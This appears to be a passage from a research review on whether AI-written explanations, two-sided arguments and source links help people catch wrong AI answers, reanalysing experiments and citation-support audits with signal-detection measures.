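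Later studies replicated the main effect and qualified it. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of good and bad explanations alike, and that adding pictures of brains had no further effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) had people choose between a good and a bad explanation. People usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. A boost to both explanations does little to change which one people choose, but a boost to the bad one alone can change their choice. The bad explanations in these studies lacked explanatory content, so the results don't show how readers respond to an argument whose reasoning supports the opposite conclusion.

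### Picking what the rule mentions

In Peter Wason's selection task, a test of logical reasoning, attention to the topic produces both right and wrong answers. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards might show B, K, 4 and 9, and the rule might be "If a card has a B on one side, it has a 4 on the other." People have to decide which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is false.

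Only a B paired with a number other than 4 would break the rule, so the answer is B and 9. Most people choose B and 4, or just B. This could mean that they look for confirmation instead of counterexamples, or that they pick the cards the rule mentions. Evans and Lynch (1973) separated the two explanations by adding negations. If the rule is "If a card has a B on one side, it does not have a 4 on the other", only a B paired with a 4 would break it, so the right answer is B and 4, and far more people choose it.

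Jonathan Evans called this tendency matching bias, in which people choose the cards named in the rule even when it contains a "not". Those choices are correct only for the negated rule, so someone who saw only the results for that rule might conclude that people understand the logic. Similarly, a reader who checks an explanation by looking for the coupon and the market rate can miss an error about which way the price moves, because both terms appear in either case.

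Matching bias is weaker when the rule is about something familiar, such as the legal drinking age, and when the cards use explicit negatives ("not a 4") instead of showing a different number. This suggests that people can process a negation but are less likely to without such help.

### From one wrong word to a wrong explanation

Most of these studies used single sentences, and the longest texts were short paragraphs. Most Moses questions replace a name, although Beucler and colleagues included some reversals, such as "In what year did Germany win the second World War?" They report results only for the whole set of questions, so we can't tell how often people missed a reversal.

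Where an error appears in a text seems to affect whether readers notice it. In a study by Baker and Wagner (1987) that Büttner summarizes, people who searched short paragraphs for false information found 80% of it when it was in main clauses and 69% when it was in subordinate clauses. The reversed bond explanation ends with "so its price rises", the claim a reader is most likely to examine. A reversal mentioned in passing in an earlier step might be easier to miss. If so, explanations with two reversals that cancel out would be particularly hard to catch, because their conclusion is right.

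The biggest difference between the Moses illusion experiments and reading an AI model's explanation is what the reader knows. Several of the experiments counted only questions that people could answer correctly afterwards, so their readers had the right fact in memory and failed to use it. Someone who asks an AI model what happens to a bond's price often has no such fact and has to work out the direction from the interest payments. The rates from the Moses studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often people accept reversed explanations. Readers who have to work out the answer could do worse, because they have no stored fact that conflicts with the text, or better, if they reach their own answer before they read the one in the explanation. Testing this requires experiments in which people judge AI answers they can't check from memory.

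## Reliance: experiments in which explanations accompany wrong answers

To test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers show one group only the AI's answers and another group the same answers with explanations, then count how often each group accepts them. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and its rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that people accept. If explanations raise both F and H, the share of correct answers that people accept, they may only have made people more willing to agree.

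### Classifiers that show their reasons

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of these studies and found that in every one, the AI alone did better than people using its help. In one study, people working alone correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, compared with 74.6% for people with the AI's help and 87.0% for the AI alone. When an AI is this much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation they don't understand.

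Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

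Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 participants. For the reviews, the standard explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, it was an argument of at most two sentences in favour of the AI's answer.

People were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

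These two effects can't have been the same size on the beer reviews. The AI was right 84% of the time, so accepting a few more answers of both kinds would have raised accuracy. For accuracy to stay level, acceptance of wrong answers must rise by 0.84/0.16, or about five times, as many percentage points as acceptance of correct ones. A lower acceptance threshold can have this effect without any change in discrimination. Suppose that someone accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If an explanation makes this person accept 96% of correct answers and leaves d' the same, F rises to 54.2%, and accuracy changes by only

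0.84 × 1 - 0.16 × 4.2 = +0.2 percentage points.

These acceptance rates are invented, but overall accuracy hid the same kind of change in the AI judges.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5%. People working alone judged most of these reviews correctly, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

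They also tried showing evidence for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because doubting the AI didn't help them work out the right answer. Participants still liked this kind of help, so their ratings didn't reflect whether it improved their decisions. When a person had picked out the evidence, 70% of participants working on beer reviews called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. On the LSAT, the figures were 63% and 45%.

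### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, from which a reader might learn more than from highlighted words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read such explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from GPT-4o mini on trivia. Each person judged 40 answers, and the models' accuracy ranged from 50% to 63% across the question sets.

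With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. Under the usual assumptions, these scores correspond to a d' of 0.32 to 0.37 for the readers and 0.94 to 1.10 for the models. The internal probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

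In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses without any reasons. There was moderate statistical evidence that length made no difference to how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the lower AUROC doesn't show that long explanations did harm.

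On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the AI's. They kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, the AI's answer had been right 39% of the time, and their replacement was right only 33% of the time. The AI was right on about half of the questions, so people accepted roughly 86% of its correct answers and 78% of its wrong ones. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better.

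One explanation used in the study contains an error that such readers can miss. In the question, a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 had to say what the two carts then have in common. It correctly answered "velocity", but one short explanation gave the reason that velocity is "conserved in collisions". Collisions conserve momentum, not velocity, and the moving cart slows to 1.5/2.0, or 75%, of its original speed. The carts have the same velocity because they are stuck together. The study scored only the answers, so a reader who found this explanation convincing would have appeared to judge well.

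Stating uncertainty did help people judge which of the AI's answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues found this when they selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. People's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that the AI might be wrong didn't tell them which option was correct.

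Making explanations more persuasive also seems to do little for people's accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction either alone or with narratives that varied in persuasiveness. The narratives had no meaningful effect on accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive ones may have made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

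### Visual puzzles and logic problems

The effect of an explanation may depend on the task. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies using Raven-style matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes, and LSAT logic questions. To separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation, they revealed the information in stages and also compared separate groups of people.

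On the visual puzzles, adding explanations to the AI's answers made people more confident but no more accurate. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people who saw an explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

This difference is less certain than it looks. The revised version of the paper, released in August 2026 under the new title *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, keeps both percentages but reports that error recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = 0.055). The result is suggestive, but too weak to justify the general claim that fluent explanations stop people from noticing errors.

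Explanations helped people on the LSAT questions. People were most accurate, and recovered from the most errors, when they saw explanations by a language model rather than probabilities or explanations by human experts. This is possibly because readers can compare an explanation of a logic question with the text line by line, whereas they have to match a description of a visual pattern with the shapes.

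This seems to conflict with the results of Bansal and colleagues, whose LSAT explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The results may differ because of who wrote the explanations. Bansal and colleagues took the arguments for correct answers from an exam preparation book, and one of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong options to match them in tone and length. A language model that has chosen a wrong option may write a weaker argument for it, with a gap that a careful reader can find. If so, explanations will become less useful for catching errors as models get better at defending wrong answers. Neither study tested this directly.

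### Screening proposals

Many real decisions have no known right answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 people, including 72 experts, who screened 48 proposals for a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The screeners decided whether proposals should pass to the next round. Each worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

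GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the proposals. Its reasons for rejecting the others were either objective, meaning that someone could check them against facts, or subjective, meaning that they depended on opinion. The share of decisions that agreed with GPT-4 was:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject for an objective reason | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
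| Reject for a subjective reason | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation had a large effect in every row. The rationale had an additional effect only on subjective rejections, where screeners had the least to check it against. Experts and non-experts responded similarly to these rejections.

Screeners who clicked more while reviewing a proposal were more likely to override an objective rejection from GPT-4 that came with a rationale. Investigating the rationale may have helped them find faults in it. But the screeners chose how much to click, so those who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have looked harder for grounds to pass the proposal.

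Agreeing with an AI isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers also had to measure quality. In the 2025 paper, outside judges rated the proposals, and screeners who saw only the recommendation selected better proposals than either of the other groups. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, but that rationales did not improve quality further.

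The press covered a newer version in August and September 2026. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that it compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Rationales made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4 even when the panel disagreed with it, and they rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that they also advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. Together, these changes suggest that the rationales made screeners more likely to reject proposals of both kinds, much as a stricter threshold would.

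The panel had only four members, and experts can disagree about which early ideas deserve support, so some of the "wrong" recommendations in this study may have been defensible. The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than those without AI, but adding a rationale did not improve on the recommendation alone in any of them.

### Wrong medical advice

Medical studies, which can compare decisions with a known diagnosis, show that wrong advice can sway people even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when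 the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

In a larger experiment, reported in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and image explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Such images usually highlight the region that influenced the prediction. As with marked evidence in a text, the highlighted region can be the right one even when the AI has misread it.

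Written explanations may not solve this. DHInsights (2026) describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and people without clinical training judged images of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. In some situations, adding explanations did more harm than good. This agrees with the results from the visual puzzles, which also used words to explain evidence in a picture.

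### When an explanation makes checking cheap

The strongest counterevidence comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, though not necessarily consciously, and that an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

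A simplified version of this account fits in one line. Let B be the value of a right answer to the reader, p the chance that the AI is right, k the cost of checking in effort, and s the share of the AI's errors that a check would catch and correct. A reader who simply accepts the answer can expect pB. If checking never leads the reader to reject a correct answer, it adds s(1 - p)B and costs k, so it is worthwhile when

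s(1 - p)B > k.

For example, if a right answer earns 10 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking catches every error, then checking adds an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents per answer. A reader who would rather give up 2 cents than make the effort will accept the answer unchecked.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account by asking people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. In one condition, a highlighted line also showed the AI's path from the start to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line closely could see the error.

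The first study had 340 participants. In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares and medium ones of 25 by 25, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without the highlighted path. In large mazes of 50 by 50, they accepted them less often with the path. The account predicts no benefit in the small mazes, because solving them takes little more effort than checking the path. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes but didn't find one.

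People could have reduced overreliance by rejecting more suggestions, both right and wrong. But with an AI that is right 80% of the time, this would usually lower overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis of the large mazes, the highlighted path raised accuracy, so it seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

Four further studies varied other kinds of effort and reward. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. A highlighted path was easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which people had to trace onto the maze themselves. Some paths changed colour where they crossed a wall. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money, just as payment had slightly reduced the Moses illusion. In the last study, people put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

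Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account explains why earlier studies found no benefit. Reading an argument about a passage, for example, takes about as much effort as answering the question from the passage. The account also fits the screening experiment, where a rationale had an extra effect only when its reasons were hard to check. It doesn't explain the conflicting LSAT results as easily, because both harm and benefit were found with the same kind of question.

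### What the account predicts for reversed explanations

Readers can spot a path through a wall from the explanation alone, just as they can spot a conclusion that contradicts its own reasoning. A reversed relation can be much harder to check, and if the account is right, the result will depend on how hard the error is to check.

Many readers can reject the reversed bond explanation by asking whether they would rather buy the old bond or a new one. Here k is small, so the explanation could reduce overreliance compared with the bare answer "the price rises". Now suppose a patient reads an explanation that one drug speeds up the breakdown of another, when the first drug actually slows it down. To check this, the patient has to look up how the drugs interact, which is the original question. The explanation has hardly lowered k, so on this account it won't help the patient catch the error.

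Checking whether an explanation is on topic takes almost no effort but catches no reversals, so both k and s are close to zero. The account assumes that people act on the effort and benefits they perceive, so a reader who takes relevance as a good sign of correctness will overestimate s. That reader may do the check, find the right concepts and accept the answer with more confidence than someone who did no checking.

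Higher stakes might not help either. They give people a reason to put in more effort, but people who spend that effort checking whether the explanation is on topic won't find the reversal. The maze experiments can't test this prediction, because the obvious way to check was to follow the line, which always exposed the error.

### What kind of wrong explanation people saw

Nearly all of these experiments vary whether an explanation is present, how long it is or how persuasive it sounds. They rarely record whether the explanation of a wrong answer was on topic, or what was wrong with it. The two that come closest are Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, where the arguments for wrong options were written to be relevant and logical, and the maze experiment, where every wrong path had the same known flaw. Where language models wrote the explanations, the errors could have been reversed relations,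 invented facts or remarks that didn't address the question, and the proportions are unknown.

Averaging over these errors can hide opposite effects. Suppose people accept 55% of wrong answers when they see no explanation. Explanations might lower this to 30% when they contain an obvious blunder and raise it to 80% when they contain a fluent reversal. If both kinds of error are equally common, people will still accept 55% of wrong answers overall, and explanations will appear to make no difference.

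One medical experiment controlled the content of the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with an AI's suggested dose, and finally with an explanation as well. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers had shuffled the contributions listed in the explanation, so each factor could appear with the size and direction of another factor's effect. The shuffled explanations named the same factors as the real ones, so a clinician who looked only at the names would have found both equally convincing. Because the researchers did not falsify the suggested doses, the experiment tests whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content. It does not measure how often a false explanation leads them to accept a wrong dose.

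## Opposing arguments, sources and contradictions as aids to readers

An explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer. Someone who reads the reversed bond explanation sees an argument for "its price rises" and none against it. A designer could add an argument for the opposite answer, link to a page that settles the question, or point out where the text contradicts itself. Three experiments offer evidence on whether these aids help people reject wrong answers that come with good-sounding explanations.

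### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. People with this education know enough to follow an explanation but usually can't solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

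Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the supporting explanations and the two-sided arguments afterwards.

In the table, "false trust" is the paper's own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The values of d' (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from the published acceptance rates and don't appear in the paper.

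| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | -0.18 | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | -0.42 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | -0.22 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | -0.39 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | -0.19 | 40.9% |

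Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The values of d' don't support this contrast. For the full trace,

d' = 0.674 - 0.100 = 0.57

c = -(0.674 + 0.100) / 2 = -0.39,

and for the two-sided arguments,

d' = 0.459 + 0.078 = 0.54

c = -(0.459 - 0.078) / 2 = -0.19.

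Traces therefore helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones about as much as two-sided arguments did, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. But traces also made people more willing to accept answers in general, while two-sided arguments left this willingness almost exactly as it was without an explanation. This gives two-sided arguments an advantage when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, although people who saw them also accepted fewer correct answers than people who saw traces.

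False trust points the same way. Because half the answers were wrong, it equals F/(H + F), where H and F are the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Without an explanation this is

0.542 / (0.604 + 0.542) = 47.3%,

the highest of the five groups, although the paper's introduction says that traces and supporting explanations increased false trust compared with this baseline. A supporting explanation did make people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of correct answers even more. Palod and colleagues put the high baseline down to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That seems right, but it also means that the explanations gave them something to go on.

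The study had too few participants for any of these differences to be reliable. The published rates for two of the groups are consistent with 96 judgements of wrong answers each, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to seven judgements. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the trace's gain in d' would run from about -0.09 to 0.93, and the interval for two-sided arguments would be about as wide. The uncertainty may be larger because each person judged eight answers and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The study therefore can't establish which kind of explanation is best, or whether any of them helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

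People's decisions depended heavily on whether they found a trace helpful, though this was only a weak sign of whether the answer was right. They said the trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for the supporting explanations, which came from a model that hadn't produced the answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones.

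It is less clear how an argument against an answer helps. In one problem from the study, the correct value of an integral is π²/4 - 2, and another option is π²/4 + 2. DeepSeek R1 got this right, and the argument against its answer was that a sign error in one step would lead to the other option. This is true, but someone who can't do the integration still doesn't know whether the model made that error. When the answer is wrong, the argument against it can point to a real mistake, which could make it more specific and convincing. The published results don't show how often that happened.

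### Choosing between two arguments

An earlier experiment compared two-sided arguments with the evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers decide whether claims were true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written using Wikipedia and meant to fool others. The workers were split into five groups of 16, and each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true.

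One group saw only the claims, and a second also saw ten passages that a search system had found in Wikipedia. A third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had generated from those passages, and its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. A fourth saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim side by side, but not its verdict. The fifth saw both the passages and the explanation shown to the third group.

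| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Search passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help at all. They also spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they hadn't noticed a difference. Arguments for both sides raised accuracy on these claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right. Since that was the case for 78% of the claims, overall accuracy with two-sided arguments comes to roughly

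0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 56 = 69%,

compared with 73% for search passages and 74% for the ordinary explanation.

Acceptance here can mean reaching the same verdict as GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation, whether or not the person saw it. People shown the ordinary explanation then had an H of 0.87 and an F of 0.65, so d' is 0.74 and c is -0.76. People shown two-sided arguments had an H of 0.73 and an F of 0.44, so d' is 0.76 and c is -0.23. By this calculation, seeing both sides made people less inclined to follow the model but no better at telling when it was wrong. People shown search passages had a d' of 0.91, but each group made only about 70 judgements in cases where the explanation was wrong, so the difference could be due to chance. In the exam study, traces and two-sided arguments also led to similar discrimination but different thresholds.

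Two-sided arguments did not beat search because readers still had to work out which side was right, and GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for the wrong one. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The argument for the claim repeated that ranking, and the argument against it gave the correct one, fifth. Both gave the same number of wins and cited Wikipedia as their source. A reader who doesn't know the rankings can't choose between the arguments from this evidence, but a passage from Wikipedia could show which ranking is correct.

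Si and colleagues examined how people explained their decisions and found that 41.8% of the explanations compared how strong the two arguments seemed. This comparison works only if the true side is easier to argue. Another 26.9% said that both arguments led to the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, or argued for it absurdly. When asked to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it responded that Neptune has 14. That argument cites the right fact but draws the opposite conclusion from it, an error that is easy to see.

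A more capable model would probably make fewer such slips, so its two-sided arguments could be harder to judge than GPT-3.5's. But it might also find more real errors in wrong answers. In the study by Palta and colleagues, seeing both sides didn't help people or AI judges either, since their average ratings of correct and wrong answers moved closer together.

### Contradictions that readers can see

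People who saw only GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation sometimes rejected a wrong one, and 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false but correctly reported that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. One participant noted that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

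In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed the effect of such contradictions in a larger experiment. They showed 308 American adults responses from an invented AI system called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Theta's response could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

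ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both the correct and the wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

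In a study by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction thus seems to cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to reject anyway.

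People accepted seven in ten of the wrong answers even when the text contained a contradiction. They may not have compared the figures with the conclusion, or they may have noticed the conflict and trusted the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues propose software that detects and highlights contradictions, which could help readers who don't make the comparison themselves.

Such software would not flag the reversed bond explanation, because its conclusion follows from its reasoning. A reversed relation produces a contradiction only if another part of the text implies the correct relation. Otherwise, the explanation is consistent, and people in this experiment accepted consistent explanations most often.

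### Links to sources

A source can expose an error that the explanation hides. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta, with d' and c again calculated from the published rates.

| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | -0.33 | -0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | -0.17 | -0.86 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | -0.55 |
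| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | -0.79 |

Explanations increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Links increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation to the bare answer mainly lowered the threshold, while adding links raised d' by 0.49 and hardly changed the threshold.

Without links, d' is negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. This results from how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They started from children's books of surprising facts and kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. On ordinary questions, people would probably accept fewer wrong answers, and links could have a larger or smaller effect.

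The links could only have helped this much because they were good. Kim and colleagues took them from the search service Perplexity and found that all the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when the response had no links.

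These figures don't show how much the reading itself helped, because people chose whether to click and those who did may already have had doubts. Even after a click, 63% of the answers were wrong. People who clicked spent about two minutes on a question instead of one.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and they checked sources far more often. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer before finding the mistake by checking sources. But the participants knew a researcher was watching, and the researchers had suggested asking for sources, so the study is weak evidence of how often people check on their own.

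Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta's answers seem more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some of that confidence was justified, because more of their answers were correct, but about two thirds were still wrong.

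An explanation next to a source seems to weaken the source's effect. People accepted 68.2% of Theta's wrong answers when they had only links, and 76.9% when they also had an explanation. They opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. People who saw only passages were right 54% of the time, and people who also saw the explanation were right 43% of the time, even though they took slightly longer. The groups were too small for this difference to be strong evidence by itself.

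Kim and colleagues suggest putting sources above the explanation so that people pay more attention to them. In a field where the model is usually right, removing the explanation could lower people's overall accuracy, because explanations also helped them accept correct answers.

### When the cited page is about the right subject

Suppose a model's answer states that old bonds gain value when market rates rise, and cites the SEC's bulletin on interest rate risk. The link works, the publisher is a financial regulator and the page is about this subject, but it states that bond prices fall when rates rise. A reader who looks only at the link, or checks only that the page is about bonds and interest rates, will become more confident in a false claim.

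Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often a citation is on topic and how often it supports the claim. They had 14 models search the web and write reports in answer to research questions. Software then paired sentences with the pages they cited and retrieved those pages. An AI judge decided whether each page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in it. These are the results for five of the models:

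| Model | Citations on topic | Citations that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |

At least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations (93.7 - 47.7) were on topic but did not support the claim. A citation picked at random has a 47.7% chance of supporting the claim, and knowing that the page is on topic raises this to at most 51% (47.7/93.7). Checking whether a citation is on topic therefore helps the reader very little, as with the invented explanations of the bond.

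The models differed much more in support than in relevance, and relevance couldn't be used to tell when support got worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 per report, the share of its citations that supported the claim fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, while at least 95% stayed on topic. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

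Some of the failures may come from the method. When a link appeared at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every preceding sentence without its own link, including any that the page was never meant to support. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. More importantly, the figures don't show how often a page contradicted a claim, because a citation also failed the support test if the page didn't mention the claim or the judge's verdict was uncertain.

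Another audit, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), used an AI judge to grade 761,495 citations from ten models on a five-point scale. A citation gets 5 if the page supports the claim and 1 if the claim appears nowhere on the page. Contradictions have a separate score. A citation gets 3 if the page argues the opposite of the claim, which is higher than the 2 for a page with only tangential evidence. The published failure rate of 30.6% counts only scores of 1 and 2, so it leaves out contradictions.

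Seo and colleagues set the limit there because a page that contradicts a claim at least lets the reader check it. That is reasonable for people who read the page, but for everyone else such a page is no more useful than one that doesn't mention the claim. Most citations in their data gave either full support or none, so contradictions were probably much less common than pages that didn't mention the claim. Readers are therefore more likely to encounter an on-topic page that doesn't support the claim, and they have to look through the whole page to find that out.

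Users' preferences suggest that they often don't check the cited sources. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who had compared two responses by models with web search. For about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Users tended to prefer responses with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285), but they preferred responses with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, so something else about responses with many citations could have attracted the votes.

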